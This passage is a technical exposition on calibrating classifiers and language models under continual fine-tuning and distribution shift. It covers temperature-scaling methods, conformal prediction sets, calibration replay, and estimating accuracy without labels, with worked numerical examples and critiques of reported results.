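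They compared the three methods on networks trained with replay. Two of the datasets were medical, with some classes much rarer than others. The table shows the mean per-task ECE at the end of training, in percent. The brackets show the change in the newest task's ECE, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Blood cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 30.8 | 35.6 | 38.1 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
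| Replayed Calibration | 12.2 (+7.7) | 10.0 (+6.4) | 14.5 (+7.2) | 9.9 (+12.5) | 14.3 (+14.8) |
| T-CIL | 12.3 (+7.3) | 9.6 (+7.1) | 10.5 (+16.8) | 10.1 (+13.3) | 13.1 (+9.6) |
| DATS | 8.8 (−2.3) | 7.6 (−1.3) | 11.8 (−2.7) | 9.9 (+0.2) | 12.5 (−1.9) |

The figures in brackets match the two-task example. A single temperature improved the average ECE but worsened the newest task's, which was less overconfident to begin with. On Tiny-ImageNet, T-CIL had the best average ECE but raised the newest task's by almost 17 points. In every case, DATS slightly improved the newest task's calibration or left it almost unchanged.

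DATS's average advantage is less certain. It is clear on CIFAR-10, but on the medical datasets it is smaller than the variation between training runs. Log-loss hardly improved. On CIFAR-100, it was 2.29 for DATS and 2.32 for the other two.

In this comparison, T-CIL gained little over Replayed Calibration when held-out examples of old classes were available. It was clearly better only on Tiny-ImageNet, and its calibration steps on CIFAR-100 took 511 seconds in total, compared with 24 for Replayed Calibration and 54 for DATS. The case for T-CIL is strongest when engineers can't keep held-out examples of old classes.

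### MT-CC: a temperature for each group of images

MT-CC chooses a temperature for each image separately, so it doesn't depend on how images arrive. Yun and colleagues based the method on a difference they found between networks trained on all classes together and networks trained on them in sequence. They sorted CIFAR-100 test images into ten groups by *logit margin*, the gap between an image's two highest logits, and found the best temperature for each group. For the jointly trained network, it was close to 2 in every group. For the network trained in sequence, it rose from 1.6 in the group with the smallest margins to 3.8 in the group with the largest, so the predictions that looked most certain needed the strongest correction. This happened because forgetting had lowered the network's accuracy without shrinking its margins to match.

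The method works as follows:

1. For each image, record the logit margin, the total probability of the old classes, the total probability of the new classes, and the probability of every class.
2. Feed these numbers to a small network with a single layer, which assigns the image to one of two groups.
3. Divide the image's logits by its group's temperature.

The method uses half of the calibration examples to train the small network and the two temperatures together, with a penalty for any gap between mean confidence and accuracy within a group. It uses the other half to refine the temperatures. Dividing all of an image's logits by the same number doesn't change its predicted class. But that number can differ between images, so their ranking by confidence can change, and the method can assign lower confidence despite a large margin. In static classification, the small network has no distinct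 groups to separate. On a jointly trained classifier, it put every image in one group, and the ECE was 0.87% with or without it.

MT-CC calibrates on T-CIL's perturbed images, so it also relies on the assumption that the classifier is less accurate on old tasks. The table gives the ECE in percent, measured as in T-CIL's experiments.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
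| No recalibration | 28.5 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 24.3 | 16.1 | 27.3 |
| MT-CC without perturbed examples | 21.3 | 16.0 | 26.0 |
| T-CIL | 15.3 | 6.0 | 19.0 |
| MT-CC | 10.2 | 4.5 | 15.8 |

On CIFAR-100, a second temperature barely improves on ordinary temperature scaling without the perturbed examples, presumably because held-out images of the newest task contain no information about how the network fails on old tasks. When the perturbed examples are included, it lowers the ECE by a further 1.5 points with 2,000 calibration examples, but by only about 0.3 points with 500 to 1,500, which is within the variation between runs.

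T-CIL's error on Tiny-ImageNet is 19.0% here, but Hwang and colleagues measured 8.1%. They stored 4,000 images for replay, while Yun and colleagues stored 2,000, and the network's error before recalibration was much higher with the smaller buffer. Absolute figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same method and dataset.

All the errors in this table are pooled over the classes learned so far, so opposite errors on old and new tasks could cancel, as they did at a temperature of 1.9 in the two-task example. The Brier score is a useful check because such errors still raise it. Compared with T-CIL, MT-CC lowered a version of the score summed over all classes from 0.498 to 0.447 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.570 to 0.556 on CIFAR-100, which supports a real gain, though a modest one on CIFAR-100. Yun and colleagues did not compare MT-CC with DATS, and the two papers average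 the ECE differently, so it is unclear which method is better when each batch comes from a single task.

Knowing an image's task may matter less for calibration than the design of DATS implies. Yun and colleagues also gave the calibration method the true task of each CIFAR-100 image and fitted one temperature per task. The ECE was 5.9%, compared with 4.5% for MT-CC's two learned groups, which each contained images from old and new tasks. One explanation is that images within a task also differ, since the network may still recognise some of an old task's classes well but no longer recognise others. Another is that the perturbed examples represent some tasks poorly, which makes temperatures fitted to a single task unreliable.

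A network that forgets less has less calibration error to correct, and how much it forgets depends partly on its architecture. A Vision Transformer trained on the same ten CIFAR-100 tasks kept an average accuracy of 91%, with an ECE of 6.2% before recalibration. Ordinary temperature scaling on the new task raised the ECE slightly, to 6.4%, while T-CIL lowered it to 5.2% and MT-CC to 4.6%.

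## Prediction sets when a language model is fine-tuned on one task after another

The methods so far correct the confidence a model attaches to its top answer. A model can also return a set of answers with a chosen coverage, such as a 90% chance of containing the correct one. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, can build such sets from any classifier. But its guarantee assumes that the classifier stays the same, and developers often fine-tune a language model on one task after another.

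### From scores to a set of answers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the model has not seen in training. About 500 is a typical number.
2. Score each example as one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
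3. With n examples and a permitted error rate α, sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, compute the same score for every possible answer and list the answers whose scores do not exceed the threshold.

Suppose a model sorts customer messages into billing, delivery and technical problems. Its scores on nine held-out messages are 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22, 0.31, 0.42, 0.60 and 0.85. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.60, so a set includes every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If the model gives a new message probabilities of 0.50 for billing, 0.42 for delivery and 0.08 for technical, the set is billing and delivery. If it gives billing 0.90, the set is billing alone.

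This works if the nine scores and the new message's score for its correct answer are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to land in any of the ten positions. The set contains the correct answer whenever the new score is among the lowest eight, which happens with probability 8/10. In general, without ties, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The scores are exchangeable if the held-out examples and the new input come independently from the same distribution and the same model scores them all.

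A poor model can reach the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. With three classes and a target of 90%, the sets contain 2.7 labels on average.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many draws of the held-out examples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that a clinic usually calibrates once and uses the same threshold for many patients. If the draw was unlucky, coverage will be too low for all of them. With 200 held-out examples and a target of 90%, coverage varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

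### How fine-tuning breaks the guarantee

Suppose developers fine-tune the message classifier on another task, and this makes its probabilities more extreme. The message that got 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 now gets 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05. The top answer is still billing, so the model's accuracy on this message has not changed. But delivery has fallen below 0.40 and dropped out of the set, so the set no longer contains the correct answer if that answer is delivery.

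The held-out scores came from the old model and the new message's score comes from the new model, so the ten scores are no longer exchangeable. To restore the guarantee, the developers can rescore the nine held-out messages with the new model. If the eighth-lowest score is now 0.75, the sets include every answer with a probability of at least 0.25, and "delivery" is in the new message's set again.

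In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured how much coverage an old threshold loses in this way. They fine-tuned five open models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on eight sequences of tasks. Seven sequences used classification or multiple-choice questions. For example, one consisted of six language tests from the GLUE collection, and another had general questions followed by legal ones. The averages here exclude the eighth sequence because it ended with programming, which has no fixed list of answers.

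The thresholds were set before fine-tuning, with a target of 90% coverage. By the end of a task sequence, the models had lost an average of 20.6 points of coverage but only 5.4 points of accuracy. The gap was widest for Llama-3 8B on GLUE, which lost 31 points of coverage and 3 of accuracy. The paper suggests that larger models are more vulnerable because their probabilities are more extreme. This fits the two Llama models, where the larger lost 24.6 points of coverage on average and the smaller lost 17.6, but not the two Pythia models, where the larger lost 17.9 and the smaller lost 20.7.

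Coverage can fall sharply even when a model forgets little. After plain fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks that mixed several kinds of shift, Llama-3 8B lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. Replaying 5% of the earlier training data reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but the coverage loss was still 22.8 points.

### Model drift and data drift

An old threshold can fail because the model or the questions have changed. Suppose it covers 90% of a task's questions with the old model and 75% of the same questions with the new one. Users then start asking harder questions, and coverage falls to 68%. Shihab and colleagues call the 15-point loss *model drift* and the further 7 points *data drift*. They prove that the total loss cannot exceed the sum of two limits. The limit on model drift grows with the distance the model's weights have moved, and the limit on data drift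 is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new data.

In their experiments, each task kept its own test questions, so any loss on a task came from changes in the model. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after fine-tuning. For Pythia-1.4B on GLUE, that gap accounted for 89% of the variation in coverage changes, whereas changes in accuracy accounted for 18%. The 89% figure is partly expected, because coverage is the share of scores below the threshold, which is one point on the cumulative distribution, so it cannot change by more than the largest gap. The comparison does show that accuracy is a poor warning sign for a loss of coverage.

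### Does coverage collapse before accuracy?

The paper's subtitle states that coverage can collapse before accuracy. Its most detailed evidence is a single run of Pythia-1.4B on the six GLUE tasks, listed here in training order. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Coverage at the start | Coverage after the first task | Coverage after the last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
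| SST-2 | 80 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| MRPC | 63 | 92 | 76 | 100 |
| CoLA | 67 | 92 | 68 | 80 |
| MNLI | 30 | 87 | 34 | 100 |
| QNLI | 39 | 87 | 64 | 98 |
| RTE | 49 | 93 | 70 | 92 |
| Mean | 55 | 90 | 67 | 93 |

The largest loss of coverage is on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After the model trained on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, its coverage on MNLI fell by 53 points while its accuracy changed by only two. Accuracy was stable on MNLI, QNLI and RTE because the model started out no better than guessing. It was right 30% of the time on MNLI, where guessing among three classes would give about 33%, and 39% and 49% of the time on QNLI and RTE, which have two classes each. The model had not yet trained on any of these three tasks, so the drop in coverage after the first task was not forgetting.

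The coverage figures on MNLI are roughly what an uninformative model would produce. Such a model's sets must contain an average of about 2.6 of the three labels to cover 87% of the answers, and about one label to cover 34%. Fine-tuning on film reviews presumably made the model more certain of its guesses, so the old threshold excluded most labels. This is a failure for anyone relying on the sets, but it differs from the case where a competent model loses coverage while staying accurate.

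SST-2 is the only task on which the model started with high accuracy. Its coverage fell to 75% after training on MNLI and was between 89% and 91% after every other step. Coverage fell further on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. It was 99% after the model trained on MRPC, 67% after the next task and 99% again after the one after that. Mean accuracy stayed within five points of its starting value of 55% throughout training on all six tasks, so the training seems to have taught the model little.

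This run also fits poorly with the paper's averages. Its mean coverage ended at 93%, higher than at the start, but the summary of results gives an average final loss of 15 points over three seeds for the same model and sequence. If this run is one of the three and losses are simple differences, the other two must have lost about 24 points each, although the paper calls this run representative. An old threshold can clearly lose a lot of coverage after fine-tuning, as the argument from exchangeability predicts and several examples in this run show. The average size of the loss is less certain, and so is the claim that coverage falls before accuracy does. A better test would use tasks that the model has learned well and track accuracy, coverage and set size on each.

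### Calibration replay: one threshold for each task

Shihab and colleagues' remedy, *calibration replay*, repeats the last step of the message example for every task:

1. For each task, store 200 labelled examples and never train on them.
2. After each round of fine-tuning, score the stored examples of every task again with the current model.
3. For each task, take the score in position 201 × 0.9, rounded up to 181, as the new threshold.
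4. When a question arrives, use the threshold of the task it belongs to.

Replayed Calibration, the earlier method for image classifiers, keeps a similar store of examples but uses it to fit an adjustment to the logits. Calibration replay does not change the model. Within each task, the stored examples and the new questions are exchangeable under the current model, so the original coverage guarantee applies again. With calibration replay, the average coverage loss on the classification sequences fell from 20.6 points to about 1.5.

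The next table compares ways to recalibrate Llama-3 8B after the mixed sequence.

| Method | Coverage loss, in points |
|---|---|
| Old threshold | 33.1 |
| New threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| New temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay, 200 examples per task | 1.8 |
| New threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples per task | 1.1 |

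A pooled threshold guarantees coverage only on average across tasks. If two tasks are equally common, it can reach 90% overall by covering 98% of the answers on one and 82% on the other. The errors cancel, as they do in a pooled ECE. Shihab and colleagues prove that the coverage shortfall on a task is at most the largest difference between any event's probability under the task and its probability under the pool, so the shortfall can be large when the tasks have little in common.

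The remaining loss of coverage shrank as more examples were stored, from 4.8 points with 50 per task to 1.8 with 200 and 0.6 with 1,000. Chance in drawing the stored examples could explain most of this loss, since the standard deviation of coverage is about 4.1, 2.1 and 0.9 points for those three sizes. But such deviations go both ways, so they would nearly cancel out on average if the loss were a simple difference from 90%. The reported loss may instead be the absolute difference from 90%.

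One of the paper's tables also shows calibration replay reducing the loss of accuracy, which it cannot do. For the mixed sequence, the table lists a loss of 1.9 points with calibration replay and 8.3 with plain fine-tuning. A new threshold changes which answers are in the set but not which one the model ranks first, so it cannot affect accuracy. Another table in the paper shows the same loss, 8 points, with and without the method. The 1.9 may be a mistake, or it may come from a model that also used a method to reduce forgetting.

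The claimed saving in storage is doubtful too. The paper compares 1,600 stored examples for eight tasks with roughly 100,000 for ordinary replay of 1% of the training data. But its experiments used 10,000 training examples per task, so 1% of the data for eight tasks is only 800 examples.

Calibration replay restores coverage, but it doesn't restore what the model has forgotten. If the model has forgotten a two-class task completely, sets with 90% coverage will contain 1.8 of the two labels on average, so they won't help anyone choose between them. The method also needs labelled examples of every old task, and the developer has to know which task a question belongs to. A developer who doesn't know could use the most permissive threshold, which keeps coverage at or above the target for every task but makes many sets larger than necessary.

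### When the data change too

Rescoring the stored examples corrects for model drift, but those examples may no longer resemble the questions users ask. *Weighted conformal prediction* deals with one form of data drift, covariate shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each held-out score by its importance weight when computing the threshold. They tested this on measurements of aircraft wing noise, where the model predicts a number and the prediction set is an interval. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the outcomes without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true importance weights brought coverage back to 90.8%.

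However, uneven weights make a sample less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the earlier example with two regions, 200 photographs had a weight of 0.5 and 100 had a weight of 2. The weights sum to 300 and their squares sum to 450, so the 300 photographs are about as informative as 90,000 / 450 = 200 equally weighted ones.

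The calculation also includes the new input's weight, paired with an infinite score because its true score is unknown. If the held-out weights total 300 and the new input has a weight of 50, its share of the total weight is 50 / 350, or 14%. That is more than the permitted error of 10%, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every answer. This is sensible because the source data hardly represent such an input.

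Weighted conformal prediction needs labelled source data but only unlabelled target inputs. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the method assumes covariate shift and requires weights that are known or well estimated. Another approach that needs no target labels adjusts the threshold by a measured gap between source and target. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) criticises such a method because measurements of the gap are unreliable when the data keep shifting.

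*Adaptive conformal inference*, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), makes no assumption about the kind of shift but needs the correct answer after every prediction. It raises or lowers the error rate used to set the threshold:

new rate = old rate + step × (target rate − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, which makes the next set larger. Each success then raises the rate by 0.005, so nine successes bring it back to 0.10. The rate is stable only if about one set in ten misses, which is the target.

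This keeps coverage near 90% over a long stream, but coverage can still differ between tasks within it. The method can also be slow to adapt. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes this to old scores that are not recalculated when new data arrive, and proposes revising them. One of the original results on how closely the rate follows its ideal value also assumed that the model does not change, which is false for a model that developers keep fine-tuning. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removed that assumption.

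### Good coverage overall, poor coverage on hard inputs

Even with labelled target data, prediction sets can reach 90% coverage overall by containing the right answer for easy inputs and missing it for hard ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses some of those labels to find the hard inputs. The method splits the labelled target data in half, using one half to train a second model, the *audit model*, to predict whether the original model's answer is right, and the other half to set the thresholds. One version requires the desired coverage separately for inputs the audit model predicts the original model will get right and those it predicts the original model will get wrong, at several cut-offs between the two groups.

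They tested the methods on artificial data with five classes, in which a tenth of the target inputs had much more random labels than the source data. An input counted as hard if the original model had at most a 50% chance of classifying it correctly. The table shows results for this version, for ordinary conformal prediction and for a model retrained on half of the target labels.

| Target labels | Method | Coverage, all inputs | Coverage, hard inputs | Average set size, hard inputs | Average set size, easy inputs |
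|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Ordinary | 89% | 45% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | Retrained | 89% | 81% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 200 | Audited | 92% | 74% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | Ordinary | 90% | 47% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | Retrained | 90% | 70% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | Audited | 92% | 93% | 4.5 | 1.3 |

Ordinary sets met the overall target but missed the correct answer on more than half of the hard inputs, and adding labels did not help with those inputs. With 2,000 labels, the audited sets covered 93% of the hard inputs by listing 4.5 of the five classes. A set that large barely narrows down the answer, but it shows the user that the model is unreliable on that input. With 200 labels, the audit model was much less effective. Retraining then covered more of the hard inputs than auditing did, but it made the sets large for all inputs.

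### Declining to answer

Software often needs one answer rather than a list. A simple rule is to accept the model's answer if the set contains only that answer and to send the question to a person otherwise. The coverage guarantee doesn't control how often the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 sets include the correct answer, and 50 of the 100 contain a single answer. If all ten sets that miss the correct answer are among those 50, then 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

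*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on two small Qwen3 language models that choose among fixed options. Each model had 27 tests, covering nine kinds of shifted data with three seeds each. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 tests of the smaller model and nine of the larger.

Their own method trains a risk score to predict errors and accepts an answer only if the score is below a threshold. To certify a threshold, they check the accepted answers on separate labelled data and require 90% confidence that the true error rate is below 10%. For example, 22 accepted answers without an error are just enough, because if the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 22 right answers in a row would be 0.9²², or 9.8%. The full method's error rate exceeded the target in four tests for the smaller model and six for the larger, but the method also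 answered fewer questions, accepting 33% of answers on the smaller model compared with 54% for the conformal rule. The guarantee covers only data like those used for certification, so these results under new shifts are only empirical.

SHIFT-JEV can also fine-tune the model as new kinds of data arrive and certify a new threshold for each. In the experiments, each kind supplied 560 labelled examples: 300 for training, 80 for deciding whether to keep the update, 20 for checks on the replay buffer and 160 for certification. In a single run on the smaller model, the error rate on the original tasks after the last update was 11.6%, above the target. On financial news, the model accepted about five of 400 answers, and 40% of those were wrong. On customer requests about banking, it accepted none. The new threshold worked well on a set of general requests, half of which fitted none of the named options,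 where the model accepted 44.5% of the answers with an error rate of 4.5%. Saeed and colleagues conclude that 160 examples are too few for reliable certification and recommend larger sets.

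## Estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data

Labels for target data often arrive late or not at all. A bank, for example, learns whether borrowers repay only after months or years. Until then, its engineers have the new applications and the model's predictions and confidence scores. They can check whether the inputs have changed, but *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) points out that such changes often have little effect on performance. Measuring them also doesn't show whether accuracy has gone up or down. Estimating accuracy directly would be more useful, but the estimate always depends on an assumption about the shift.

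### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Suppose a hospital diagnoses a disease from two blood markers, A and B. In the source data, patients with the disease have high levels of both, and everyone else has low levels of both. At a second hospital, one marker is high and the other is low in 40% of patients, and the data are unlabelled.

A model that looks only at marker A is right about every source patient. Its accuracy at the second hospital depends on which marker the disease follows. If it follows A, the model is right about 100% of patients. If it follows B, the model is right only about the 60% whose markers agree. The unlabelled data can't settle the question:

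1. An estimation method can use the model, the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data.
2. All of these are the same in both worlds, which differ only in the target labels.
3. The method therefore gives the same estimate in both worlds.
4. The true accuracies are 100% and 60%.
5. An estimate of 80% is off by 20 points in both worlds, and any other estimate is off by more than 20 points in one of them.

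More unlabelled data does not help, because step 2 holds for any amount. The model's confidence does not help either, because the model computes it from the inputs. Estimating accuracy requires an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

Choosing between models is just as difficult. A model that looks only at marker B has an accuracy of 60% in the first world and 100% in the second, so the ranking of the two models reverses. Whichever model the hospital picks, it has a regret of 40 percentage points in one of the worlds.

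### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating accuracy on a target distribution is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for it. Suppose someone knows the source distribution perfectly, including its labels, and the distribution of target inputs. They can determine the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if this knowledge leaves just one possibility for the probability of each label given each target input. If two possibilities remain, at least one classifier has a different accuracy under each. Anyone who knew these probabilities could also build the best possible classifier for the target.

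Therefore, no method works for every kind of shift. At the flu clinic, for example, half of the patients in January had flu. The software flagged 80% of those with flu and 10% of the others, so it was right about 85% of patients. In July it flags 17% of patients. If this is label shift, 10% of the July patients have flu, and the software's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 89%.

Now suppose the shift is a covariate shift and the flag captures everything relevant in the symptoms. In January, 89% of flagged patients had flu and 82% of the others did not. If these rates still hold, accuracy in July is 0.17 × 0.89 + 0.83 × 0.82 = 83%. The same unlabelled data imply a rise in accuracy under one assumption and a fall under the other.

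### When a few labels are enough

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, ask the closely related question of what data is needed to find a classifier that works on the target. They assume that the inputs can be represented, for example by marker A alone, so that the representation keeps all the information needed to classify the source data, every target input is close to some source input, and nearby source and target inputs have the same best label.

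The data needed depend on how many wrong candidates remain. If marker B had misclassified some source patients, the source data alone would rule it out. If B's readings at the second hospital, but not A's, were far outside the range seen at the first, the unlabelled target data would rule B out. In the two-worlds example, both markers pass both tests, so choosing between them requires target labels.

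Very few labels may be enough. If the disease follows either A or B, one labelled patient whose markers disagree shows which. Five patients chosen at random have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including at least one such patient.

### Which assumptions can be checked

Assuming covariate shift is not enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the source data contain no patients whose markers disagree. Both worlds are consistent with labels that stay the same for every input seen in the source. The assumption determines the model's accuracy only if the overlap condition also holds.

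Other assumptions can also determine the accuracy. Label shift is enough if the classes are distinguishable, and Chen and colleagues' intermediate assumption that the labels and a few features shift together can also be enough. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on one classifier performing reasonably well on both source and target. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues acknowledge that if no such classifier exists, no method of reweighting the source data can be expected to give an accurate estimate.

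Unlabelled data can contradict some of these assumptions but cannot confirm any of them.

| Assumption | What unlabelled target data can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | Whether the target inputs resemble source inputs | Whether the same inputs still have the same labels |
| Label shift | Whether the target inputs could be a new mix of the source classes | Whether they are such a mix |
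| Labels and a few features shift together | Whether such a change could produce the target inputs | Whether it did |
| One classifier works on both | How often candidate classifiers disagree on the target | Whether any of them is right there |

In the clinic, for example, a flagged share of 90% would rule out label shift, because the software flags at most 80% of either class. A share of 17% is consistent with label shift but doesn't prove it.

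The source labels can also be incomplete. A bank observes repayment only for the applicants it approved, and a hospital has test results only for the patients it tested. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to labelled cases that were unlikely to get a label. If the bank approved one in four applicants of a certain kind, each approved one counts four times, in addition to the usual importance weight. On hospital records, the resulting estimates followed the true target error more closely than methods that corrected only for missing labels or only for the shift. The correction assumes that approval depended only on recorded features. Ulichney and Coston note that neither this assumption nor covariate shift can be tested directly with the available data.

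### A bound with one unknown term

Instead of an estimate, one can look for an upper limit on the target error. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, derives one from a quantity that requires no target labels. For a model h and a collection of comparison classifiers, the *shift multiaccuracy error* is

the largest value, over all classifiers f in the collection, of (share of target inputs on which h and f disagree − source error of f)

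The target error of h is at most this quantity plus λ, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the collection achieves. Whenever h is wrong, either f is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of f plus the share of target inputs on which they disagree. Adding and subtracting the source error of f, and choosing the f with the lowest total error, gives the bound.

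In the hospital example, the collection contains the two single-marker models. Both have a source error of zero, and they disagree on 40% of target patients, so model A's shift multiaccuracy error is 0.4. In each world, one of the models is perfect on both hospitals' patients, so λ is zero. Model A's error is therefore at most 40%, and its accuracy at least 60%, which is correct in both worlds. A model that flips a coin whenever the markers disagree differs from each single-marker model on 20% of target patients, so its error bound is only 20%, which is its actual error in both worlds.

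The result improves on earlier guarantees for trained classifiers, which also added the lowest source error in the collection. To remove that term, training must make the classifier *multiaccurate*, meaning that its prediction errors average out to about zero for every function in a collection. Kim and colleagues also used this condition. If source and target are the same and the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, λ is 20% and the guarantee falls from 30% to 20%, which is still twice the best classifier's error.

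The two-worlds argument still applies to the bound, because λ depends on the target labels. If the disease follows neither marker at the second hospital, λ could be large even though the unlabelled data would look the same. Stavropoulos notes that λ generally can't be estimated without target labels.

### Three estimates from one small dataset

The simplest estimators use only the model's confidences. Suppose a classifier is right on eight of ten held-out source images. Its confidences, in descending order, are

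source: 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66, 0.57

target: 0.97, 0.93, 0.89, 0.82, 0.76, 0.69, 0.67, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54

The mean confidence is 0.85 on the source and 0.75 on the target.

*Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the mean confidence on the target data, which gives 75%. This does not correct for the classifier's overconfidence of 0.05 on the source data.

*Difference of confidences* subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the source accuracy. If source accuracy is 80% and mean confidence falls from 85% on the source data to 75% on the target data, the estimate is 80% − (85% − 75%) = 70%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method because average confidence tended to overestimate accuracy, while changes in confidence followed changes in accuracy. Another version in the paper uses a regression,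 fitted on artificially shifted datasets, to learn how much accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence.

*Average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, is the method of Garg and colleagues. It works in two steps:

1. Choose a threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy. Here eight of ten must be above it, so 0.70 is a possible choice.
2. Count the share of target examples above the same threshold. Five of ten are above 0.70, so the estimate is 50%.

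The eight source images above the threshold need not be the ones the classifier got right. Only the totals have to match.

With so few examples, ATC is sensitive to the threshold. Any value between 0.66 and 0.77 fits the source data, but the estimated accuracy ranges from 70% just above 0.66 to 40% just below 0.77. With thousands of source examples, neighbouring confidences are much closer together, so the choice of threshold matters less.

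### When average confidence is exact

Average confidence is exactly right if the model is calibrated on the target. Among answers with confidence p, a share p is then correct, so

target accuracy = sum over p of (share of answers with confidence p) × p = mean target confidence

If the model is not calibrated, the estimate's error is at most the calibration error on the target, measured without binning. It can be smaller because overconfidence and underconfidence may cancel, as they partly did in the earlier example of 100 predictions. Białek and colleagues prove a similar bound for any performance measure that averages individual prediction scores between 0 and 1.

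Conversely, anyone who knows the target accuracy can calibrate the model by reporting that figure as the confidence of every answer. Finding the accuracy and calibrating the model are therefore equally hard. Making the confidences informative as well would require reliable accuracy estimates for separate groups of answers, such as those with confidence near 0.9.

Difference of confidences is exact if the model is overconfident by the same amount on source and target. If the model's mean confidence on the source equals its accuracy there, the method gives the same result as average confidence. ATC is exact if the share of target examples above the threshold still equals the model's accuracy on the target.

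All three fail when accuracy changes but confidence does not. The classifier of sharp and blurred photographs had a confidence of 0.8 on every image. When blurred photographs became more common, its accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but average confidence and difference of confidences would both still give an estimate of 80%. ATC could not find a suitable threshold, because any threshold would have either all the images above it or none.

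### How well thresholding worked in 2022

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text datasets after fitting a temperature on source data. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
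| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row. Average confidence and difference of confidences had nearly equal errors except on the satellite images, as expected if temperature scaling had brought mean source confidence close to source accuracy.

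Living-17 groups ImageNet's living things into 17 broad classes. In the last row, the test images showed subgroups that the network had not seen in training, as if it had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. ATC's error more than tripled. On a similar dataset of objects, ATC's error for new subgroups was 20 points. In one comparison, fitting a regression to difference of confidences on familiar subgroups reduced that method's error on new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any regression.

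A simple model of a shortcut feature helps explain ATC's success and its failures. Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, and the real evidence favours the right class by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 10. The shortcut adds 2 to the right class when it is helpful and 2 to the wrong class when it is misleading. The network is wrong when the shortcut is misleading and the evidence is below 2, which happens on 20% of the images with a misleading shortcut. If the shortcut is misleading on 10% of source images, the source error is 2%.

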